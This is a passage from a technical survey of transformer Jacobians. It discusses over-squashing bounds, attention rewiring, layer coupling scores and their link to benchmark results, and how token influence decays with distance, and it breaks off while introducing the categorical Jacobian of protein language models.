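For $\alpha = 0.1$, 24 layers and a text of 1,000 tokens, the last token receives about 8 percent of the total influence, the tenth token 0.7 percent and the 500th token 0.05 percent. The sum over $r$ decreases all the way to the end of the text, so the weakest sources are the tokens just before the last one, at about 0.02 percent each, although the paper describes the pattern as a U-shape with a weak middle. The formula therefore explains an advantage for early tokens and for the last token, but not a gradual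 preference for recent ones, which a model would have to learn in training.

Depth also affects methods that turn a text into a single vector for search. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared using the final state of the last token with using the mean of all final states. For a text of $n$ tokens, they bounded the influence of source token $s$ on the last token by $K_L M_{ns}$ and its influence on the mean by $\frac{K_L}{n} \sum_t M_{ts}$. The constant $K_L$ depends on depth, and the matrix $M$, whose rows sum to one, combines attention and skip connections over all layers. They concluded that the mean is more robust to over-squashing.

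The three-token example does not support this as a general rule. After ten layers, token 2 has a weight of 0.11 in the last state and 0.06 in the mean. In the limit of infinite depth, both depend on the first token alone. Ding and colleagues still found large gains from using the mean. On the retrieval test ArguAna, Mistral 7B scored 45.7 out of 100 with the mean and 10.7 with the last state. These gains could have other causes, such as the fact that the last state is specialized for predicting the next token.

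### What an upper bound can establish

An upper bound of zero proves that a dependence is absent, but a large upper bound does not prove that one is present, because the true value may lie anywhere below it. Barbero and colleagues' infinite-depth proposition states that the derivative with respect to the first token equals one, but the proof shows only that its norm is at most one in the limit.

Changing the sign of the value weight in the three-token example creates a large gap between the over-squashing bound and the true dependence. With a value weight of $-1$, each layer subtracts the attention average, and the end-to-end Jacobian is $(I - A)^2$. Token 3 depends on tokens 1, 2 and 3 by 0.05, $-0.30$ and 0.25, but the bound still gives 0.85, 0.90 and 2.25 because the norms of the attention terms have not changed. As layers are added, the true dependence on all three tokens tends to zero,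 while token 1's share of the bound tends to one. Fixed attention, stable mixing and unlimited depth therefore do not guarantee that the first token has any influence.

A bound built from the full blocks is tighter. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* takes the norm of each layer's actual block, including the score term, multiplies these norms along every path and adds up the products:

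$$\|J_{ts}\| \le \sum_{\pi: s \to t}\; \prod_{(\ell,\, u \to r) \in \pi} \big\|G^{(\ell)}_{ru}\big\|.$$

The paper uses this sum to bound a per-token sensitivity score. The bound doesn't assume constant attention, but it requires computing the blocks first. In the example with negative value weights, the sum gives 0.25 for the dependence of token 3 on token 1. This is well below 0.85 because the full block of token 1 on itself already includes the cancellation between attention and the skip connection. It is still five times the true value of 0.05 because paths with opposite signs cancel in the Jacobian but not in a sum of norms.

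The same paper proves that the score is exactly zero when no causal path connects a source to the target. With ordinary attention, every earlier token has a path to the target, so the result guarantees a zero score only for later tokens. In models with a limited attention window, where each position attends only to itself and the $w - 1$ positions before it, influence can travel at most $L(w-1)$ positions in $L$ layers, so the score is also zero for earlier tokens beyond that distance.

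### The runway cascade

The over-squashing bounds above run from the input to the final state. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, bounded the sensitivity between any two layers. For a source at layer $\ell$ and a target $r$ layers later,

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_t^{(\ell+r)}}{\partial x_s^{(\ell)}}\right\| \le C^r \left[(I + A^{(\ell+r-1)}) \cdots (I + A^{(\ell)})\right]_{ts}.$$

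They prove it by induction, adding one layer at a time. Like Barbero and colleagues, they treat attention weights as constants, and they absorb normalization and the feed-forward network into the constant $C$.

Lee and Clark call the indirect paths between two tokens their runway. In the three-token example with skip connections, token 3's dependence on token 1 is 0.85, of which 0.15, or 18 percent, comes through token 2. After ten layers the indirect share is 55 percent. Token 3 has limited control over this share, because its attention to token 2 scales token 2's whole vector and can't separate the part that came from token 1.

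Lee and Clark argue that redundant information can therefore accumulate without changing the attention weights. If the runway has added the same vector $c$ to every source, all the scores for a given query change by the same amount, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Because the weights sum to one, the head passes on $W_V c$ in full, and the shared component continues into the next layer. They call this a runway cascade. However, their derivation holds the query fixed. If the target's own vector also contains $c$, its query changes and the weights can change with it. The algebra also does not show that a shared component is redundant, since it could carry useful information such as the topic of the text. Lee and Clark acknowledge that feed-forward networks and layer normalization complicate the analysis.

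Their remedy, runway-aware rewiring, lowers attention to sources that resemble the token just before the target. With $u_s$ for the value vector of token $s$ in one chosen head, it computes

$$\rho_{ts} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{u_{t-1}^\top u_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \hat a_{ts} = \frac{a_{ts}(1-\rho_{ts})}{\sum_k a_{tk}(1-\rho_{tk})}.$$

The idea is that the preceding token already summarizes the runway, so information from a source similar to it has probably reached the target by other paths. The target, the preceding token and the first token keep their original weights before the rescaling. The change adds no parameters and is equivalent to adding $\log(1 - \rho_{ts})$ to the attention scores.

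Lee and Clark trained standard and rewired models with 50 to 750 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text, mostly with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The rewired models did slightly better at the training length and much better on longer contexts.

| Measure | Standard | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 124 million parameters | 3.255 | 3.238 |
| Validation loss, 757 million parameters | 2.905 | 2.894 |
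| Loss on books, 1,024 tokens | 4.297 | 4.263 |
| Loss on books, 2,048 tokens | 5.578 | 5.342 |
| Loss on books, 4,096 tokens | 7.070 | 6.802 |
| Training speed, tokens per second | 88,955 | 61,039 |

In another test, models with about 450 million parameters had to repeat a five-digit passkey hidden in a text. At 1,280 tokens, the standard model succeeded less than 20 percent of the time and the rewired one more than 60 percent. At 1,216 tokens, the standard model did worst on passkeys near the middle of the text, while the rewired model showed no such dip. On five reasoning tests, the rewired model scored 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than the standard model on four and 0.9 points lower on the other. The rewiring made training 31 percent slower and text generation 10 percent slower, and generation used 14 percent more memory.

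These results support the architecture change more strongly than the theory behind it. Replacing the preceding token with an average of all preceding tokens worked about as well. Rewiring also gave lower loss than ALiBi, a position encoding that reduces attention steadily with distance, but the rewired models use rotary encodings, so the models differed in position encoding as well as rewiring. The paper lists two losses for the smaller rewired model, 3.238 and 3.195, so its advantage over ALiBi is either 0.04 or 0.09. Lee and Clark also measured how distinct the token vectors were in each layer. The rewired model's vectors were more distinct than the standard model's in the early and middle layers but more similar at the end. They did not measure the Jacobians of either model, so it is unknown whether rewiring reduces influence along indirect paths.

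## Measurements of direction: which token pairs act through the same directions

Coupling depends on the trained weights and the text, so its strength has to be measured. Aubry and colleagues did this in a study at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. The models they tested come from more than eight organizations and range from GPT-2, whose smallest version has 117 million parameters, to the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They computed layer Jacobians without the skip connection on prompts from six standard benchmarks.

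### The coupling score

Take two blocks, $J = USV^\top$ and $J' = U'S'V'^\top$, from any two layers and any two token pairs. Let $U'_K$ and $V'_K$ hold the first $K$ left and right singular vectors of $J'$. The coupling matrix is

$$A = U_K'^\top J\, V'_K.$$

(In this section $A$ always means this matrix and not the attention matrix.) The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the response of $J$ along the $i$-th output direction of $J'$ when the input moves along the $j$-th input direction of $J'$. If the two blocks share their leading singular vectors, $A$ is diagonal and contains the $K$ largest singular values of $J$, which form the matrix $S_K$. The coupling score measures how far $A$ is from this ideal:

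$$c_K(J, J') = 1 - \frac{\|A - S_K\|_F}{\|s_K\|_1},$$

where $\|s_K\|_1$ is the sum of the $K$ largest singular values of $J$.

Suppose $J$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and the singular vectors of $J'$ are those of $J$ rotated by some angle, the same for inputs and outputs. With no rotation, $A$ equals $S_K$ and the score is 1. At 45 degrees,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|A - S_K\|_F = 1, \qquad c_2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67.$$

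At 90 degrees, $A$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and its distance from $S_K$ is $\sqrt 2$, so the score is $1 - \sqrt2/3 \approx 0.53$. The score is above one half even though the strongest direction of $J'$ is now the weakest direction of $J$.

The score also depends on how much the singular values differ. The first section compared two blocks of equal size whose strongest and weakest directions were exchanged in the same way. The singular values in each block differ by a factor of three, and the two blocks score 0.29. If only the output directions turn by 90 degrees, the blocks with singular values 2 and 1 score $-0.05$.

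The score doesn't depend on the size of either block, but it does depend on their order. Suppose one block has singular values 1.01 and 0.99, the other has 2 and 1, and their singular vectors are rotated by 45 degrees relative to each other. The score is 0.99 if the first block is used as $J$ and 0.67 if the second is. The first block scales all input directions by nearly the same factor, so its matrix is almost the same in any rotated basis.

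### Self-coupling and context coupling

Aubry and colleagues made three comparisons between tokens. Self-coupling compares the diagonal blocks $J_{tt}$ and $J_{t't'}$, each token's effect on itself. Context coupling with a fixed source compares $J_{ts}$ and $J_{t's}$, the effects of one token on two later ones. Context coupling with a fixed target compares $J_{ts}$ and $J_{ts'}$, the effects of two earlier tokens on the same later one. For each comparison, they fixed two layers and took one block from each.

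The trained models showed strong self-coupling. A grid of plots, one for each pair of tokens, shows the absolute values of the entries of $A$. In trained models, the plots have a clear diagonal and small values elsewhere. The same models with random weights don't have this pattern. A similar grid for the last token of the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is" compares layers 9 to 16 and shows coupling across depth.

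Context coupling is less consistent. With either the source or the target fixed, the plots of trained models show the diagonal for some token pairs but not others, and the plots of untrained models again lack it. Aubry and colleagues say only that the strength varies between pairs. They don't report an average score for context coupling or count the coupled pairs, and they don't describe the pairs in linguistic terms, so it is unknown whether the coupled pairs are, for example, neighbouring words, a verb and its subject, or pairs that involve the first token. The study's poster, *Transformer Block Coupling & its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* by Aubry, Meng and colleagues, describes coupling as blocks that "adopt a common basis" across both depth and tokens. For context coupling, it shows one grid from Llama-3 8B, with a fixed target and two randomly chosen layers.

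The plots are also more lenient than the score. At 90 degrees in the example above, $A$ is diagonal, and only the order of its entries shows that the strongest direction of one block is the weakest of the other. The plots also use absolute values, which removes signs. If one block is the negative of the other, the same input change pushes the output in opposite directions in the two blocks. The plot looks the same as for identical blocks, but the score falls to $1 - 2\sqrt5/3 \approx -0.49$ for singular values of 2 and 1.

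*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) measured end-to-end blocks with a fixed target. It computed detached Jacobians, which hold the non-linear parts of the model fixed, for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". It then translated the leading output directions for each source token into a list of vocabulary tokens. The lists differed, but many contained words for bridges and local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge. The source tokens therefore appear to push the same prediction along different but related directions. This evidence comes from one prompt, and the detached Jacobians omit the score pathway, so the real blocks could be more or less alike.

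### Shared weights as a possible explanation

Aubry and colleagues don't explain why some token pairs are coupled and others are not. One possible reason is that all pairs in a layer share the same value and output matrices, so pairs connected by the same heads should act through the same directions. This is an inference that no study has tested.

In this example, a layer has two heads. Each head reads one direction and writes one direction, and all four directions are perpendicular to each other. The table gives the attention weights of three token pairs and their scores against the first pair, with $K = 2$ and the score terms left out.

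| Token pair | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Coupling with pair 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

The second pair has half the influence of the first but is perfectly coupled to it. The third has the same influence as the first but is barely coupled to it, because it relies mainly on the other head. The contrast is this sharp only if heads use separate directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that each head's value and output matrices have low rank, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream. In one layer of the model it examines, most heads read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones, but the effect is very weak.

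The score terms and the feed-forward network complicate the explanation, because the query and the feed-forward derivative both change from target to target. Coupling should therefore be more common with a fixed target than with a fixed source, but there are too few published plots to show whether it is.

Shared weights also can't explain the plots on their own, because the plots compare blocks from two different layers, which have different weights. The layers must also be aligned with each other. Untrained models may show no such alignment because the random weights of two layers are independent, so their blocks have no directions in common even if all the pairs within each layer do.

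A suitable test would compute the context blocks of many token pairs within one layer, record how much each head contributes to each block, and check whether pairs with similar head profiles have higher coupling than pairs with different ones. Repeating the calculation with only the value terms, and then with only the score terms, would show which of them accounts for the coupling. The same comparison could be run on an untrained copy of the model. If value terms dominate and attention is nearly uniform, pairs within one untrained layer should already be strongly coupled, and training would not be needed to explain the coupling.

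### Coherence across lags and texts

Another way to compare directions is to apply the same input change and check whether the responses point the same way. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* for blocks that run from some layer to the final one. The Jacobian lens, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, averages such blocks over many texts and lags and uses the mean to translate hidden states into words. Ostrow and colleagues asked which input directions still produce a response after the averaging.

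For a unit input direction $v$ at source $s$, let $J_{s+\tau,\,s}\,v$ be the response at lag $\tau$, and let $\bar J$ be the mean block over all lags and texts. Write $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ for the average over lags and $\mathbb{E}_c$ for the average over texts and source positions. The length of the mean response is then a product of three factors:

$$\|\bar J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_{\text{lag}}(v)\,\rho_{\text{text}}(v),$$

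$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|Jv\|, \qquad \rho_{\text{lag}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau Jv\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|Jv\|}, \qquad \rho_{\text{text}} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}Jv\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau Jv\|}.$$

The magnitude $a$ measures influence. The two coherences lie between 0 and 1 and measure agreement in direction. The first, lag coherence, measures it between targets at different lags from one source, and the second measures it between texts. Lag coherence is similar to context coupling with a fixed source, but it concerns only the chosen direction $v$. For equally long responses at two lags, it is 0.71 if they are perpendicular and zero if they are opposite.

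Ostrow and colleagues tested the factors in an artificial task with hidden variables that move around a ring of eight places. At each step, one variable stays where it is, one advances two places, and one jumps to the opposite side. The model is given their locations only occasionally and has to predict the next observation. An observation of the third variable supports opposite predictions at alternate later positions, so its effects on different targets point in opposite directions and cancel when averaged. For this variable, the theory gives a lag coherence of $(1-r)/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the fraction of the information that survives each step. With $r = 0.8$, the coherence is 0.11, compared with 1 for the variable that stays where it is.

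The theory predicts that the leading singular vectors of the mean Jacobian represent the three variables in order of their lag coherence. In two-layer transformers trained on the task, the singular vectors followed this order in every training run when the blocks started at the first layer, and in all but one run when the blocks started at the second.

In another experiment, which varied coherence between texts, a visible key sometimes reversed the meaning of an observation. For one variable this happened half the time, so an ideal predictor's average response to it would be zero. The transformers' coherence was much higher than the ideal for that variable and lower than the ideal for variables whose meaning was more stable. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased toward treating information the same way regardless of context. They measured coherence only in these toy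 models, so the values for token pairs in real text are unknown.

### The floor of the score

Aubry and colleagues' score is high for blocks that share no directions at all. Suppose $J$ has no response that links the leading input directions of $J'$ to its leading output directions. Then $A$ is zero and

$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\|s_K\|_2}{\|s_K\|_1},$$

where $\|s_K\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. This is the floor of the score, the value for two unaligned blocks. If all $K$ singular values are equal, it is $1 - 1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.68 for $K = 10$ and about 0.95 for $K = 410$. Blocks that work against each other can score lower, as the example with reversed signs showed, so the floor isn't a strict minimum. But it is a good estimate of the score by chance. When the singular vectors of $J'$ point in random directions and $K$ is a tenth of the embedding size,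 $A$ retains on average only 1 percent of the squared Frobenius norm of $J$.

A steep spectrum, in which the first few singular values are much larger than the rest, lowers the floor:

| Singular values | Floor for $K = 10$ | Floor for $K = 410$ |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt i$ | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Proportional to $1/i$ | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Each half of the one before | 0.42 | 0.42 |

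The score therefore combines two properties, as a simple factorization makes clear:

$$1 - c_K = \frac{\|A - S_K\|_F}{\|s_K\|_2} \times \frac{\|s_K\|_2}{\|s_K\|_1}.$$

The first factor is 0 for perfectly coupled blocks and 1 for unaligned ones. The second depends only on the singular values of $J$. If $J$ has 410 equal singular values, the second factor is 0.05, so the score ranges only from 0.95 for no alignment to 1 for perfect alignment. A score of 0.9 can mean substantial alignment in a block whose singular values fall off steeply and no alignment in a block whose singular values are nearly equal.

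Aubry and colleagues typically use the sum in the denominator, but their definition allows other norms. Dividing by $\|s_K\|_2$ would remove the second factor and give unaligned blocks a score of zero regardless of their spectrum. In the two-by-two example, the scores for 0, 45 and 90 degrees would then be 1, 0.55 and 0.37.

The floor doesn't affect the matrix plots, because unaligned blocks produce no diagonal. The evidence for self-coupling and context coupling comes from these plots, so it doesn't have this weakness, but it isn't quantified.

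### The correlation with benchmark scores

In the study's most prominent result, models with higher coupling do better on benchmarks. Aubry and colleagues set $K$ to a tenth of the embedding size, computed each model's mean coupling, and compared it with the model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. A linear fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.8 with a p-value of about $10^{-9}$, which together imply a sample of roughly 25 models.

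The coupling in this comparison describes how similarly different layers process one position, because it compares the diagonal blocks of the last token across all pairs of layers. The correlation doesn't include any blocks from one token to another, so it can't show that models with stronger context coupling perform better.

Aubry and colleagues hypothesize that coupled layers move token vectors along simpler trajectories, and that simpler models generalize better. The correlation between coupling and benchmark score held for several other choices of $K$, expressed as a percentage of the singular vectors. Coupling also predicted the score better than the number of parameters, the number of layers or the embedding size did.

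The second check limits how much the floor could contribute through $K$ alone. The models' embedding sizes run from 768 to 8192, so $K$ runs from 77 to 819, and with equal singular values the floor rises from 0.89 to 0.97. Wider models would then have higher coupling scores even without alignment. But if width explained everything, coupling could not predict performance better than embedding size does. Models of the same width also differ widely in performance. For example, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 1.1 2B have the same number of layers and embedding size, but their benchmark scores are 42.75 and 30.0.

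The shape of the spectrum is harder to rule out as a cause of the correlation. With $K = 410$, an unaligned model whose singular values fall as $1/i$ has a floor of 0.81, and one with equal singular values has a floor of 0.95. If better models have flatter leading spectra, part of the correlation would arise without any difference in alignment. Aubry and colleagues report that the distribution of singular values varies considerably between models, so the floor must vary too. Changing $K$ doesn't remove the problem, because a flatter spectrum tends to raise the floor at every $K$. The size of this contribution can't be determined from the published figures. Correlating each factor in the factorization above with the benchmark scores separately would settle the question, as would repeating the regression with $\|s_K\|_2$ in the denominator.

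The averaging adds a smaller distortion. As the formula is written, the mean covers all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself, and those pairs always score 1. They make up 8 percent of the pairs in a 12-layer model and about 1 percent in an 80-layer one. This raises the scores of shallow models more, and shallow models tend to perform worse, so it would weaken the correlation rather than create it.

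Other differences between the models could also produce the correlation. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and scores 62.35, while Pythia 12B was trained on 0.3 trillion and scores 38.82. Since coupling increases during training, longer training could raise both coupling and performance without either causing the other. Aubry and colleagues plot training tokens against benchmark scores in a separate figure but don't include them among the alternatives to coupling. The p-value also overstates the evidence because it assumes the models are independent data points. Many belong to a few families, and the study found that coupling follows a similar pattern across the layers of related models. In the Llama models it is highest in the middle layers, and in the Gemma models it starts high and declines steadily.

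Within a single model, coupling also depends on the prompt. Aubry and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", a phrase that often improves answers, to mathematics problems. Coupling rose in the Llama models, hardly changed overall in the Gemma models, and fell in Phi-2. They didn't report whether the answers improved, so this experiment can't show whether coupling generally rises when reasoning improves.

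### Whether input and output directions match

The coupling matrix compares the input directions of one block with those of another, and does the same for output directions. In their discussion, Aubry and colleagues also assume that the top left and right singular vectors of each block are equal. Together with coupling across depth, this gives $J^{(\ell)} \approx U S^{(\ell)} U^\top$ at every layer $\ell$, with a single matrix $U$. A vector along a shared direction with singular value $\sigma$ would then grow by a factor of $1 + \sigma$ in each layer, which would explain the exponential growth they observed in the residual stream.

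The idea comes from image classifiers. In *Residual Alignment* (2024), Li and Papyan compared the blocks of a 34-layer residual network, an image classifier with skip connections. The diagonal pattern persisted when they swapped the left and right singular vectors, so the layers' input and output directions are the same. The alignment disappeared when they removed the skip connections. For language models, Aubry and colleagues define the corresponding matrix, $V_K'^\top J\, U'_K$, but their figures show only $A$.

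Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, found little sign of shared input and output directions. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. For each layer they averaged the Jacobians over all passages and compared the subspaces spanned by the top $k = 64$ singular vectors:

$$\text{self-alignment} = \tfrac1k \|V_k^\top U_k\|_F^2, \qquad \text{forward alignment} = \tfrac1k \|U_k^{(\ell)\top} V_k^{(\ell+1)}\|_F^2.$$

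Self-alignment is the overlap between a layer's own input and output directions. Forward alignment is the overlap between one layer's output directions and the next layer's input directions. Both equal 1 for identical subspaces and average $k/d$ for random ones, which is about 0.016 for Llama and OLMo and 0.025 for Gemma.

The average forward alignment, with and without the skip connection where they report both, was:

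| Model | With skip connection | Without skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.016 | not stated |

Values for Llama and Gemma are at or near chance, but OLMo's are 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14 when the skip connection is left out. That is several times the chance level but far from 1. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that layers use the residual stream as a shared workspace and don't pass their strongest outputs directly to the next layer.

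Self-alignment in Llama rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end. Much of this comes from the skip connection, whose identity matrix has the same input and output directions and makes up a growing part of the Jacobian in later layers. Without the skip connection, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. That is up to 13 times the chance level, so the input and output directions are related, but it is well below the value of 1 that identical singular vectors would give. The measure can also overstate the match, because it compares whole subspaces and can equal 1 even when the directions within them are in a different order.

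These results contradict the claim that input and output directions are shared, and therefore also the explanation of exponential growth based on it. Suppose every layer has the same block $\sigma u v^\top$, with unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and $\sigma = 0.1$. If $u = v$, a vector along $v$ grows by a factor of $1.1^{32} \approx 21$ over 32 layers. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, each layer adds the same amount along $u$, so the growth is linear and the vector's length increases only by a factor of 3.4. The coupling between any two layers is perfect in both cases.

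The same example shows why the results don't contradict the coupling scores. When $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, self-alignment and forward alignment are both zero, but every coupling score with $K = 1$ is 1. Fernando and Guitchounts didn't compare the inputs of one layer with the inputs of another, or outputs with outputs, so they didn't test coupling across depth.

They didn't test coupling between tokens either. They passed each token's vector alone through an isolated copy of the layer, so there was no second position to influence. This also changes the diagonal block, because a lone token's attention weight on itself is 1, whereas in a real text the weight is split between the token and earlier ones. The blocks they measured therefore differ from those of Aubry and colleagues.

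Averaging the Jacobians before decomposing them could distort the comparison too. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 blocks with a lag of one token in each of four language models and found that the mean's singular values and leading directions differed from those of the individual blocks. They also constructed blocks that all have the same steep spectrum, but whose mean has a completely flat spectrum.

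Averaging can't explain the whole discrepancy in self-alignment, though. If every block had the form $USU^\top$, each would be a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Their mean would be too, so its self-alignment would be 1. Because the measured values are low, at least some individual blocks must lack this form. Averaging could still hide a symmetric leading part if that part varies between passages while a weaker, asymmetric part doesn't.

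*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) suggests that where the input and output directions of feed-forward networks do match, their signs are mostly opposite. It splits the Jacobian of the network's update into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, then compares the trained pairing of hidden units' read and write vectors with random pairings of the same vectors. The symmetric part was stronger with the trained pairing in every case. In all but the last two layers of OLMo 1B, negative eigenvalues accounted for more than 97 percent of the sum of that part's squared eigenvalues. A change along a direction with a negative eigenvalue produces an update that tends to reduce the change, whereas the growth formula needs updates that add to it. Self-alignment can't distinguish the two because it squares the overlaps.

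The path bounds in the previous section limit the influence of one token on another by multiplying the norms of successive blocks. The product is exact only if each block's strongest output direction is the next block's strongest input direction. If forward alignment is similarly low for the blocks of a real text as for the isolated ones, the bounds substantially overestimate the effect along a typical path.

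Even so, few directions carry appreciable weight through the full depth of the model. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the mean Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama and measured the product's effective rank, which reflects how many singular directions carry appreciable weight. It was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama, and 5.9 in Gemma. If contributions from earlier tokens pass through the same bottleneck once they reach the target, end-to-end blocks with a common target would have similar output directions even where their layer Jacobians do not. Golden's word lists for each source are related but different, which fits this expectation only loosely, and no study has computed coupling scores for end-to-end blocks.

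## Measurements of size: which positions matter and how far back

To find which tokens a prediction depends on, we need only the sizes of the Jacobian blocks, not their directions. Maiorca and colleagues measured how influence falls with lag in natural text, using 16 transformers from six model families. Their figures cannot be checked directly, because nobody has a complete list of the true dependencies in an English text. Proteins, RNA and DNA allow such a check, because experiments show which positions in a molecule interact.

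### The current token's share

For each prediction, Maiorca and colleagues compared the block of the current token with the sum of all the blocks in its row:

$$\frac{\|J_{tt}\|_F}{\sum_{s \le t} \|J_{ts}\|_F}.$$

The median share was between 22 and 48 percent, depending on the model. In a text of 1,000 tokens, an equal split would give each token 0.1 percent. The current token's block was above zero at every sampled position in every model.

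The share is large partly because of the skip connection and partly because many next tokens depend strongly on the token just before them, as in fixed phrases. Even so, earlier tokens together account for 52 to 78 percent of the total.

### Decay with distance

To cover all 16 models, Maiorca and colleagues measured the effect of distance with the cheaper gradient of the next token's log-probability. Influence fell roughly as a power law of the lag $m$:

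$$\text{influence} \propto m^{-a}, \qquad a \approx \tfrac12 \text{ to } \tfrac23.$$

Between a fifth and a third of the influence came from tokens more than 512 positions back. Influence decayed more slowly with distance in larger models, although most of the 16 models belong to just two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

| Measurement | Result | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Current token's share | median of 22% to 48% | norms of sampled Jacobian blocks |
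| Exponent of the decay | about 1/2 to 2/3 | next-token gradient |
| Share from beyond lag 512 | 1/5 to 1/3 | next-token gradient |

All three results come from the same 100 documents. The wider corpus is mostly English and consists largely of excerpts from the Pile, a public collection that includes novels, medical abstracts and chat logs. The models read at most 2,048 tokens of each document.

Under this power law, a token at lag 100 has 22 to 32 percent of the influence of a token at lag 10, and a token at lag 1,000 has 5 to 10 percent. But there are ten times as many tokens at lags 100 to 999 as at lags 10 to 99. Each tenfold step outward therefore multiplies the combined influence by $10^{1-a}$, a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. For a target with 999 earlier tokens, the combined influence of those tokens divides as follows:

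| Lag | Number of tokens | Share if $a = 1/2$ | Share if $a = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 9 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 to 99 | 90 | 22% | 27% |
| 100 to 999 | 900 | 70% | 58% |

If influence decays with distance with an exponent of 1, each tenfold band of distance contributes about the same amount. More distant bands contribute more if the exponent is below 1 and less if it is above 1. With an exponent of 2, the most distant 900 of 1,000 tokens would contribute only about half a percent of the total.

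The share from beyond lag 512 depends on the target's position. By the same calculation, it is 22 to 30 percent of the earlier tokens' total influence for a target at position 1,024 and 40 to 51 percent for one at position 2,048. Once the current token's influence is included in the total, the measured range of a fifth to a third is plausible for a mixture of target positions, but it isn't a fixed property of the models. If the same decay continued over 100,000 tokens, 84 to 93 percent of the earlier tokens' influence on the last target would come from beyond lag 512.

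The sum of the gradient lengths is proportional to the change in log-probability when every earlier embedding moves the same small distance in its most effective direction. If the embeddings instead move in independent random directions, their effects partly cancel, and the expected squared change is proportional to the sum of the squared lengths. Squaring doubles the exponent, so tokens at lags 100 to 999 would account for only 11 to 31 percent of this second sum. Distant tokens therefore matter much more for coordinated changes than for random noise.

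The power law also describes an average. A single prediction may depend on a name 700 tokens back and on little else outside its own sentence. Averaging many such predictions, each depending on a token at a different distance, could still produce a smooth curve.

Maiorca and colleagues found the same power-law decay in Mamba and RWKV-4, two types of language model without attention that carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size state. The power law therefore does not require attention and may instead reflect how far apart related words are in natural text.

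This slow decay may violate an assumption in their theorem on agreement between models. The theorem requires the combined influence from beyond lag $k$ to approach zero as $k$ grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the text length $n$. If the decay exponent $a$ stays below one at all distances and the individual blocks keep their size as the text grows, the combined influence increases as $n^{1-a}$ and no such rate exists. The decay may become steeper beyond 2,048 tokens, where they have no data. They also describe an alternative proof that uses squared norms and doesn't need this assumption.

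### Recent tokens and the pull towards early ones

The theoretical results on depth seem to predict the opposite pattern, since influence shifts towards the first token as the number of layers grows. For a target at position 1,000, the formula for an untrained 24-layer model with a mixing coefficient of 0.1 gives the tenth token 14 times the influence of the 500th. The measured power law gives the tenth token only 63 to 71 percent of the influence of the 500th.

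The main difference is how far back attention reaches. With these settings, a path uses attention in 2.4 layers on average. The formula assumes uniform attention, so the first attention step from position 1,000 lands at about position 500 on average, and the second at about 250. If a trained model's attention reached back only ten tokens on average, a typical path would end 24 tokens back, far from the start of the text. With unlimited depth, the theorems imply that both kinds of path would still end at the first token, but real models have too few layers for that limit to apply.

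The over-squashing bounds also overstate the strength of paths that use attention several times, and these paths cause the pull towards the start. Maiorca and colleagues estimated how much a change weakens when it passes through two heads in different layers. If the heads' value-output matrices have random orientations relative to each other, the norm of their product is about $\sqrt{d_h/d}$ times the general bound, or 0.18 times for Llama-3 8B. Training can align heads that work together, so the real weakening may be smaller.

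Averaging by lag could also hide an effect of the first token. A text of 2,048 tokens has 1,536 pairs at lag 512, and only one of them has the first token as its source, so extra influence from that token would barely change the average. At lag 2,000 there are only 48 pairs, so the same extra influence would raise the average more and make the decay look slower. The power law is therefore compatible with a strong first token. Separating the first token's effect from the effect of lag would require fixing the target and plotting influence by source position.

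### The categorical Jacobian of protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, which come in 20 common types. The chain folds, so residues far apart along it can end up next to each other. Experiments that determine a protein's three-dimensional structure reveal these contacts. Contacts also leave traces in evolution. When one residue mutates, its partner often has to change too for the protein to keep its shape, so the two positions vary together across related proteins.

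ESM-2, a protein language model, learns from sequences alone by filling in hidden residues. It uses the sequence on both sides, so in this model a source can also come after its target. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, developed the categorical Jacobian to find out which pairs of positions the model treats as dependent. For a protein of $L$ residues, the calculation has four steps:

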